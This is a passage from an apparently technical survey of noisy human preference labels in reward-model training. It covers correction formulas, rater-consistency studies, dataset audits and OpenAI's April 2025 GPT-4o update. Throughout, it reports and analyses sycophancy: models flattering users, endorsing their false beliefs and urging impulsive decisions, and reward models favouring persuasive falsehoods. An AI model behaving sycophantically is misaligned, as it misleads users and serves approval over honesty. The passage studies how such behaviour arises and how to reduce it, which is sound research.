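where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, the same denominator as in the Rogan–Gladen formula. If both rates equal 1 − ε, this is robust DPO. The derivation covers one pair at a time, so sensitivity and specificity can take different values for every topic, length difference or type of rater. The expected total is still the clean loss.

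For the advice pairs, J is 0.60. Each of the 650 labels for the longer response contributes 1.08ℓ₁ − 0.08ℓ₂, and each of the 350 labels for the shorter one contributes 1.58ℓ₂ − 0.58ℓ₁. The total is 500ℓ₁ + 500ℓ₂, the same as the reference labels would give. A label for the shorter response gets more weight because it is more likely to be correct. Raters who favour longer responses rarely choose the shorter one by mistake, so 93% of the labels for the shorter response are correct, compared with 73% of those for the longer one.

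The guarantee concerns averages, and the corrected loss on a single label can fall without limit. Since ℓ₂ − ℓ₁ equals d, the loss for a label of "first" can be rewritten as ℓ₁ − d × (1 − sensitivity) / J, which keeps falling as the score difference d grows. Among many similar pairs with labels in both directions, the opposing terms balance. But a network that memorises individual pairs could lower its loss indefinitely by pushing every score difference in the recorded direction. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that the parameters are bounded.

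A safer alternative is the likelihood method from epidemiology, with σ(d) in place of a patient's probability of having the disease. Training minimises the negative log probability of the label the rater recorded, a loss that never falls below zero. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object to the version with a single flip rate because its expected value differs from the clean loss. However, with correct error rates, unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, both losses reach their minimum at the same scores.

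Both methods need the error rates, and how much damage a wrong rate does depends on the kind of training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning in which an automatic judge marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). It corrects each mark by putting it into the Rogan–Gladen formula in place of the recorded share. The algorithm then compares several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the average mark, which cancels any constant error, so poorly estimated rates only make the training signal too strong or too weak. Training on pairwise labels has no step that cancels the error in this way, so wrong rates change which response the model learns to prefer, as the pooled correction did.

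The protection also assumes that the judge's error rates don't vary with the answer, though they may vary with the prompt. El Mansouri and colleagues motivate their work with judges that accept wrong solutions because they contain a phrase like "Let's solve this step by step". Such errors depend on the answer, but their correction would treat wrong solutions the same with or without the phrase, so those containing it would keep their advantage.

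They also calculated how many checked examples are enough to estimate J. For the advice pairs, estimating J to within 10% with 95% confidence would take about 2,400 pairs where the longer response is better and as many where the shorter one is. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the usual normal approximation gives a number closer to 300 of each. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of rates for all prompts in their experiments and left prompt-specific rates to future work.

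### From biased labels to a sycophantic model

The harm from an uncorrected bias depends on the language model as well as the labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this dependence for sycophancy, defined there as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed.

Let A be 1 for a response that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Let w be e^(reward / β), the factor by which ideal training with a drift penalty reweights each response. The trained model's agreement rate is therefore the average of A × w divided by the average of w, where both averages run over the starting model's responses. Subtracting the starting agreement rate gives

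change in agreement rate = Cov(A, w) / E[w].

Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses tend to have higher weights. If p is the starting agreement rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses, the change equals

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / E[w].

The starting model matters because of the factor p × (1 − p). Suppose the biased reward gives every agreeing response 0.5 more than every correcting one. A model that agrees 30% of the time before training will agree 41% of the time after training with β at 1, and 76% of the time with β at 0.25. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 7% even with the smaller β, because it seldom produces agreeing responses.

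When training changes the model only slightly, the agreement rate rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and falls if they have a lower one. Stronger training gives more influence to the few responses with the highest rewards, which can reverse the direction. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while most correcting responses score 0 and a few score much higher. If a tenth of the correcting responses score 3, agreeing responses still have the higher average reward. Starting from 50%, the agreement rate rises to 55% under lighter training (β = 2) but falls to 15% under stronger training (β = 0.5), which heavily favors the corrections that score 3. The average reward gap in a sample of responses is therefore a good guide to the effect of light training, but is less reliable for heavy training.

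Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one response agrees and the other corrects, and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, this average equals the reward gap, which is the average reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. Log-odds give extra weight to lopsided comparisons, so agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. For example, if 80% of agreeing responses each have a 65% chance of winning and the other 20% are so bad that they each have a 5% chance, agreeing responses win 53% of the time but their average reward is 0.09 lower.

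If the choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the result is guaranteed only when the average log-odds exceeds a certain margin. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is off by two percentage points on average, the average log-odds must exceed 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22, to guarantee a positive reward gap. Below the margin, the average log-odds and the reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses where the average log-odds is 0.32 and the reward gap is −0.07.

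Their analysis asks whether training makes the model more sycophantic than it was at the start, which only a strong bias would do. If the correcting response should nearly always win, raters generally have to be wrong about half the time before agreement earns the higher reward. A milder bias can still do a lot of harm. Suppose the agreeing response should win 5% of comparisons but raters choose it in 30%. With β at 1 and similar pairs throughout, a model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time would fall to 2% with reference labels and to 16% with the recorded ones. Sycophancy decreases in both cases, but the biased labels leave seven times as much.

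The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose has the same limitation. They subtract a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief, equal to

β × log(m₁ / m₀)

if that is positive and zero otherwise. If agreeing responses all score 0.5 too high, the penalty is 0.5. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalised one is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. In that sense it is the smallest correction that works. But it only returns the model to its starting agreement rate. In the example with 16%, the penalty would be zero.

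Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It holds the average agreement rate at its starting level, but, like the pooled error rates, it can be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. Both versions need an agreement detector and a way to identify false beliefs, and the language model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

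Their experiments measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took questions from datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and wrote prompts in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with three open reward models trained on human comparisons. The supportive responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models, although the largest had over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

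Shapira and colleagues then drew N responses per prompt from a different language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward gap favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

This is good evidence for the step from reward to behaviour, but the evidence for the step from labels to reward is weaker because the experiments did not examine the raters' choices. The two sets of instructions may also have produced differences in tone, confidence or length, and the researchers did not control for length or the intensity of sentiment. Reward models that give higher scores to an encouraging tone would show the same gap. Agreement is also not always an error on these prompts. For example, one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though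 they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy.

### Whether it is enough to know where labels are biased

Developers may have a good idea of which topics mislead their raters without knowing how often. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) argues that flagging the biased contexts is enough to learn the right behaviour there. If so, developers would not need reference labels.

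Gaikwad imagines two possible worlds that differ only in a fraction α of contexts, called hard. In these contexts the best action in one world is not the best action in the other. In the first world, labels in hard contexts favour the better action with probability ½ + ε, and in the second with probability ½ − ε. Labels elsewhere are coin flips. A learner who does not know which world it is in can request up to n labels. Gaikwad's lower bound on its worst-case expected loss is

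(γ / 4) × e^(−n × α × κ),

where γ is the value lost by choosing the best actions for the wrong world and κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε) measures how much each label in a hard context is supposed to reveal. The bound shrinks quickly as labels accumulate. Gaikwad then claims that a learner with a flag on the hard contexts can bring the loss down to any target η with about log(γ / η) / (2αε²) queries, by counting whether most labels there favour the better action.

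The argument fails when there are only two responses to choose from, as in the synthetic example that Gaikwad describes. Take a hard context with ε at 0.1:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Better response | A | B |
| Chance that the label favours the better response | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that the label favours A | 60% | 60% |

Switching from one world to the other reverses both which response is better and the direction of the bias. These reversals cancel, so the learner sees the same labels in both worlds. In the proof, Gaikwad counts how often the label matches the better response, but the learner can't do this without already knowing which response is better.

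The labels are identical in both worlds, so no number of them can distinguish the two. Any choice in a hard context is right in one world and wrong in the other, so if the stakes are the same in both, no learner can guarantee an expected loss below γ / 2. Gaikwad's lower bound is true but far too low. With 1,000 labels, 5% of contexts hard and ε at 0.1, it is only 0.4% of γ, while the real minimum is 50%. The claim about the flag is false in this setting, because the flag shows where the labels are unreliable but not whether to follow or reverse them.

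The claim does hold if there is a third response, C, that is worse than A in both worlds. Labels comparing A with C would then favour A 60% of the time in the first world and 40% in the second, so the learner could tell which world it is in. But this works only because the learner already knows that A is better than C, which makes the comparison a reference label (a comparison with a known answer).

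A flag is still useful for deciding which pairs to check. Suppose a developer knows that raters in a certain context are right either 60% or 40% of the time, but not which. Gaikwad's majority test can settle this if an expert supplies the reference labels, and checking about 150 pairs keeps the chance of a wrong conclusion to at most 5%. If 5% of prompts belong to that context, a random sample would need about 3,000 prompts to include 150 of them. With a flag, the expert can review just the 150. Later in the paper, Gaikwad similarly suggests that developers estimate the size of the bias from adjudicated comparisons.

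### Why recorded labels cannot separate preference from error

The problem with the two worlds arises in any context, because the recorded share depends on the true share, the sensitivity and the specificity, and the recorded labels don't determine any of them. The 65% recorded for advice is compatible with the following combinations, among many others.

| True share for the longer response | Sensitivity | Specificity | Interpretation |
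|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100% | 100% | A real preference for longer advice |
| 50% | 95% | 65% | No preference, and raters biased towards length |
| 80% | 75% | 75% | A strong preference, partly hidden by random mistakes |
| 30% | 100% | 50% | A preference for shorter advice, hidden by a strong bias |

Assuming that raters do better than chance doesn't help. Let q be the recorded share and p any true share, both strictly between 0 and 1. Choose a small positive number t and set

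sensitivity = q + t × (1 − p) and specificity = 1 − q + t × p.

With these rates, the recorded share is exactly q. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 equals t, which is positive, so the labels are better than chance. Every true share between 0% and 100% therefore fits the data equally well. More labels make the estimate of q more precise but do not reduce the uncertainty about p.

Assuming the Bradley–Terry model does not help either. Suppose a rater scores each response by its true quality plus a bonus for length, and the bonus is larger for advice than for factual questions. The rater's choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with the bonus included in the reward. Choices by someone who actually values length more in advice would look exactly the same. The reward model fits both equally well, so neither its loss nor its accuracy on held-out recorded labels would reveal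 the bias.

Collecting several labels per pair can help if raters make mistakes independently, because the pattern of their disagreements then helps estimate how often each rater is wrong. Disagreements give no information about mistakes that all the raters share.

Some methods nevertheless estimate error rates from the recorded labels alone. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that each pair has its own probability of a flipped label and learn that probability during training. They calculate it with a logistic regression, the flip model, from the responses' lengths, their predictability under the language model, and their implied rewards. They then put the flip probability into the likelihood and update the flip model and the language model in turn. Xu and colleagues argue that this recovers the true preferences if the flip model is accurate, but its accuracy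 can't be checked from the labels.

The method's assumptions determine which errors it can find. Xu and colleagues use the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, so the flip probability does not depend on which response is longer. If nothing else distinguishes the pairs, an advice pair gets the same flip probability whether the longer or the shorter response is better. Flips at equal rates in both directions leave a 50–50 split unchanged, so the method can't explain the recorded 65% as a length bias on top of an even split. For any flip rate below one half, its estimate of how often people prefer the longer response would be at least 65%.

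The training schedule also relies on the tendency of networks to learn general patterns before they memorise odd examples. Xu and colleagues train the language model briefly, then use it to start estimating which labels were flipped. This suits scattered mistakes, but a systematic bias is itself a general pattern, so the model may learn it early and then use it to judge which labels are wrong. If the estimated flip probability for a pair exceeds one half, training pushes the model towards the opposite of the recorded label. That corrects a real mistake, but it would also reverse a sincere judgment that was merely unusual.

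Reference labels on advice prompts let a developer estimate the sensitivity and specificity there and, if J is not zero, solve for the true share. Without reference labels, the developer could assume that people value length equally in both contexts and attribute the whole difference between 50% and 65% to error. That assumption happens to be correct in this example, but if people really did prefer more detailed advice, it would erase that preference.

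## What existing preference datasets reveal

Most preference datasets come without reference labels, so nobody can calculate the sensitivity or specificity of the labels they do contain. Researchers can still check whether raters give the same judgment twice and which features the preferred responses share. Neither check measures error directly, because raters can repeat a mistake and can have good reason to prefer the shared features.

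### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Ten participants judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable and tested their models only on the strong ones.

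A repeat rate can be turned into an error rate under a simple assumption. Suppose a rater has a fixed preference on every pair and records the opposite with probability ε, independently each time. The two labels agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε².

An agreement of 68% gives an ε of 20%. With only 75 comparisons, any ε from about 12% to 31% would fit. Some participants may also have changed their minds or switched to the "about the same" option.

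The formula misses any error that a rater repeats when judging the same pair again. In the earlier length example, raters mislabelled 190 of 1,000 pairs, mostly in favour of the longer response. If they judged all the pairs again and made the same mistakes, agreement would be 100% and the formula would give an ε of zero.

AI judges can have the same problem, since a model that gives the same answer on every run may be wrong every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the self-consistency of two AI judges separately from their agreement with people. The scores of its nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.967. Random variation among the raters therefore probably explains little of any disagreement with the judges, although raters who shared a bias could agree just as closely.

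### Near-duplicates in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few datasets include planned repeats. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched for accidental repeats in two datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, people talk to language models and score the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various prompts are.

They converted each prompt into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. They kept pairs of items that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

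The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check at the same threshold, the rate was 54.9% across 43,933 pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs and that scores differed by 23.7 points on average. Those figures fit the larger set much better than the set of 683.

Many of these differences may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses, and different responses to the same prompt can deserve different scores. In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to score four of those pairs differently. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Of the 240 inconsistencies, 106 (44%) were expected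 differences, in which the rater scored the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful over 15 points higher.

The other three pairs are a cleaner test, because each makes the same request in different words.

| Request | Raters | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average harm score for each wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 100 | 5% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses | 90 | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
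| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Large differences between the scores for the two wordings are about as common for the app prompts as for the reactor prompts, but the patterns differ. For the app, some raters scored the first wording higher and others the second, and the averages barely differed, as they would with random error. For the reactor, one wording scored 15 points lower on average, which suggests an error that depends on the prompt. One rater gave the two reactor wordings 100 and 0. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The higher-scoring reactor prompt asks to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", which a rater could reasonably find more dangerous than the other wording, which asks to maximise power output.

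### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to those with the same prompt, response and model. This left 44 cases, whose scores differed by 15 to 90 points and by 35 on average. They read each exchange and classified it by its content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

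| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot, from whatever stands out | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the response or misunderstands the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
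| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The 44 cases don't show how often people change their scores, because the researchers selected only cases where the score had changed. Calculating that rate would also require the number of exact repeats that received similar scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses.

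They also point out that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, and treat this as support for the classification. But they had defined a non-attitude partly by content that gives no plausible basis for a preference, so this result follows largely from the definition. The matching steps also did not require the earlier conversation to be the same, so a user might score "You're welcome" highly after good advice and poorly after bad advice.

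### Why consistent raters gave higher harm scores

Unstable scores matter more for a reward model if they lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a lean in PluriHarms, using a different measure of consistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

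inconsistency ratio = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores).

A ratio near 0 means the rater scores everything in the theme similarly, and a ratio near 1 means the scores vary as much as those in a random selection. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

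A rater who scores everything near the top of the scale, say between 90 and 100, would not automatically look consistent, because the variance is small both within a theme and across random sets, and the ratio of the two stays near 1.

The ratio can be lower for a rater who scores only the harmful prompts near the top of the scale. Suppose a lenient rater gives five prompts in a harmful theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and five harmless prompts 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict rater scores every prompt 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100, so the harmful prompts get 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The ratio for the harmful theme is about 0.2 for the lenient rater and 0.03 for the strict one, although their judgments are equally stable. The upper limit of the scale could therefore account for part of the correlation. The lower limit would have the opposite effect in themes with mostly harmless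 prompts, where lenient raters' scores bunch near 0.

The ratio can also penalise careful judgment. A theme may include both mild and severe requests, and a rater who distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than one who scores them all the same.

### What happens after filtering raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To imitate a small annotation team, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters instead of from all of them, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't give the total number of prompts in this simulation, so readers cannot recalculate the 18.6%. They also don't report how many verdicts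 would change if they drew from a random half of the raters.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can change the majority verdict without removing any errors. Suppose 60% of the consistent half and 30% of the inconsistent half consider a prompt harmful. Only 45% of the full group considers it harmful, so the filter reverses the verdict. If the inconsistent raters are simply more permissive, the filter has removed a point of view. This is selection bias, as in a study that includes only patients with complete medical charts.

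Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, sex, politics and other characteristics hardly predicted how inconsistent a rater was. Filtering is therefore less likely to exclude a particular demographic group, but the remaining raters would still be stricter on average. Reference labels for the prompts whose verdicts changed could show whether filtering improved those verdicts. Without such labels, the 18.6% measures only how much the choice of raters matters, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

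### Objections to the consistency tests

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness doesn't fully explain raters' inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with content and wording. The results for the reactor prompts give this argument some support, since carelessness alone would not lower the average score for one wording. But carelessness could explain much of the variation in scores for the app prompts, where the averages were almost equal.

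Another objection is that a statistical model of noisy choices can already handle unstable answers. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues agree in such cases, but argue that the statistical model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a choice that depends on wording or presentation order. They want developers to drop or downweight non-attitudes (answers that reflect no real preference), rewrite confusing questions and keep genuine disagreements. They concede that more flexible noise models could account for a lean towards permissive answers, but say these models would not show which remedy to use.

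They accept that thorough testing is expensive but argue that a basic check isn't. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their first answer. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend repeating at least 15–20 items per person to estimate individual consistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these checks cannot detect a consistent misunderstanding. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every repeat test while judging different qualities. Finding such differences would require interviews with raters or statistical comparisons between groups.

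### Sycophancy in human preference data

Another approach is to test which features predict the labels. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected a response's odds of being chosen when the other features were equal.

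The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. Matching the user's views remained among the top predictors when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or hid individual features, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more.

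This analysis shows which traits raters prefer, but not whether their labels are wrong. A vegetarian recipe for a user who asked for one and a response that endorses a user's false belief about vaccines both match the user's views, but preferring the recipe is not a labeling error.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring error by using 266 common misconceptions, so they knew which response was accurate. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the false response 45% of the time. Each false response was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The test therefore shows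 that people can prefer unusually persuasive falsehoods, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary datasets contain such mistakes.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. It applied an AI grader to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website, and to Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. It matched human judgments on about 92% of test items.

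The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
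| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often concentrated where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF fits this description because its gap is much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena fits less well because its gap for invalid moral claims is the largest in the table. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

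Knowing that a claim is false also doesn't show which response is better. The more agreeable response could be better overall if, for example, the other ignores most of the question.

Sycophancy could also come from sources other than preference labels. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how closely training examples aligned with a "sycophancy direction" in a model's internal activations. Preference data did not score consistently higher than the example answers models learn to imitate earlier in training.

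### When a correlation is evidence of error

Length raises the same question as agreement. As in the earlier advice example, a 65% win rate for longer responses could reflect either a real preference or a bias. Adjusting for other features, as Sharma and colleagues did, rules out only explanations that involve those features.

Finding errors in preference labels requires reference labels on the same pairs. Suppose raters prefer the longer response in 65% of pairs, while experts prefer it in only 50% of a different set. The longer responses in the experts' set may be worse, so the difference doesn't show that the raters were biased.

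If the experts instead review 200 of the original pairs, their disagreements with the raters can show whether the raters' errors are related to length. Suppose the experts prefer the longer response in 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 100, and the raters disagree with them on 30. If the errors are unrelated to length, about 15 should fall in each group. If the raters wrongly chose the longer response 25 times and the shorter one five times, their errors are clearly biased toward length, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

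Experiments that change only the length of a response can show whether length itself affects ratings, but researchers still need a reference to decide how much it should.

### Errors that only inspection revealed

Software can flag suspicious labels without any reference labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP.

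The estimated noise ratios that Pan and colleagues report may include correct labels that are hard to predict. Their method scores each response separately, so a good response can look mislabelled if raters rejected it only because the other one was better. Like the flip model of Xu and colleagues, Cleanlab may also flag correct labels that contradict a systematic bias its model has learned.

Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, found a systematic error in the UltraFeedback dataset by reading examples. GPT-4 had written a critique of each response in the dataset and given it an overall score. Argilla's staff sorted the responses by score and noticed that some at the top were poor. These responses had highly negative critiques but were listed with a score of 10, the maximum. The staff soon found hundreds of such cases and later identified about 2,000.

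The critiques exposed the problem because they included the reasons for each judgment. Asking GPT-4 to judge the responses again might not have exposed it. If the fault lay in how the scores were stored, consistent critiques would have led to the same wrong scores.

Argilla replaced the overall scores with the average of GPT-4's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. This changed the preferred response in about half of the comparisons, but most of those changes may not be corrections of the bug, because the two scoring methods can also give different weight to different qualities. For example, *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, a single verdict has to favour one of them.

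Argilla then trained a model called Notus with the same recipe as an existing model, Zephyr, changing only the preference data. Notus scored 91.4% on the AlpacaEval benchmark, compared with 90.6% for Zephyr, and 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34. The two models' scores were close on both benchmarks, even though half of the preferred responses had changed.

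## Feedback from deployed systems

Once a chatbot is in use, its developers can collect far more ratings from users than they could pay raters to provide. But users choose which answers to rate, so their ratings can be misleading even when they are all sincere.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory.

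Offline tests, which run a model on fixed datasets, generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its deployment tests tracked it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and launched the new version.

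The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on the same measurement. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among its A/B test metrics, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the A/B test then shows that users approve. Diet studies that check one self-report against another have the same weakness. OpenAI overruled its expert testers, whose judgment was the closest thing it had to a reference label.

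OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good. OpenAI's earlier and shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Doing so would change which outcome the company measures, whereas a statistical correction would keep the same outcome and adjust for errors in recording it.

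### Two kinds of error in a thumbs-up

Errors can enter thumbs ratings when users decide whether to rate an answer and when they choose which button to press. An epidemiologist would call the first problem selection bias and the second misclassification.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers that agree with the user and 10,000 that correct the user, and careful review would find 60% of each kind good. Users rate 4% of the good agreeing answers and 2% of the bad ones. For corrections, they rate 2% of the good answers and 4% of the bad ones, because people who dislike being contradicted leave a rating only to complain about a fault.

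| | Agreeing answers | Correcting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers, out of 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Good answers that users rate | 240 | 120 |
| Bad answers that users rate | 80 | 160 |
| Thumbs-up share if every rating is right | 75% | 43% |
| Thumbs-up share with mistaken ratings | 88% | 32% |

Even with no mistaken ratings, answers that agree with the user look far better than answers that correct the user, although both kinds are equally good. In the last row, which adds misclassification, half of the people who rate a bad agreeing answer give it a thumbs-up because they miss the fault, and a quarter of those who rate a good correction give it a thumbs-down out of annoyance.

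A reward model that predicted the log-odds of a thumbs-up from these ratings would score agreement 2.7 higher than correction, although the gap should be zero. If experts reviewed all 600 rated answers and replaced every mistaken rating, the gap would shrink to 1.4. Checking rated answers can't remove the remaining 1.4 because it comes from who chose to rate.

To correct for selection, the developer needs reference labels on answers that nobody rated. Experts could review a sample from all 20,000 answers and estimate how often good and bad answers of each kind receive ratings. The developer then weights each rated answer by one divided by its chance of receiving a rating. Since users rate only 3% of the answers in this example, the experts would need to oversample the rated ones.

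### What the episode leaves open

OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the sycophancy. It explained that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the changes as a whole weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

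The second mechanism, which doesn't require biased ratings, is that adding a new signal reduces the weight on the primary one. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 higher. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the total weight, the flattering answer still scores 0.2 lower overall, but at 40% it scores 0.1 higher. A new signal that scored both answers equally would also do some damage at 40%, because it would reduce the penalty for flattery from 0.5 to 0.3.

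Separating these explanations would require training otherwise identical models, each with one of the changes, and testing them for sycophancy. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a comparison or gives the weight of the new signal. The company had tested the changes individually before combining them, but tests that don't measure sycophancy can't rule out any of the changes as a cause.

It is also unclear whether the ratings were errors. A user who gives flattery a thumbs-up may have enjoyed it, and the rating then accurately records that enjoyment. The rating is an error only if it is meant to measure something else, such as whether the user would still approve of the advice a month later.

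### Other attempts to train on user reactions

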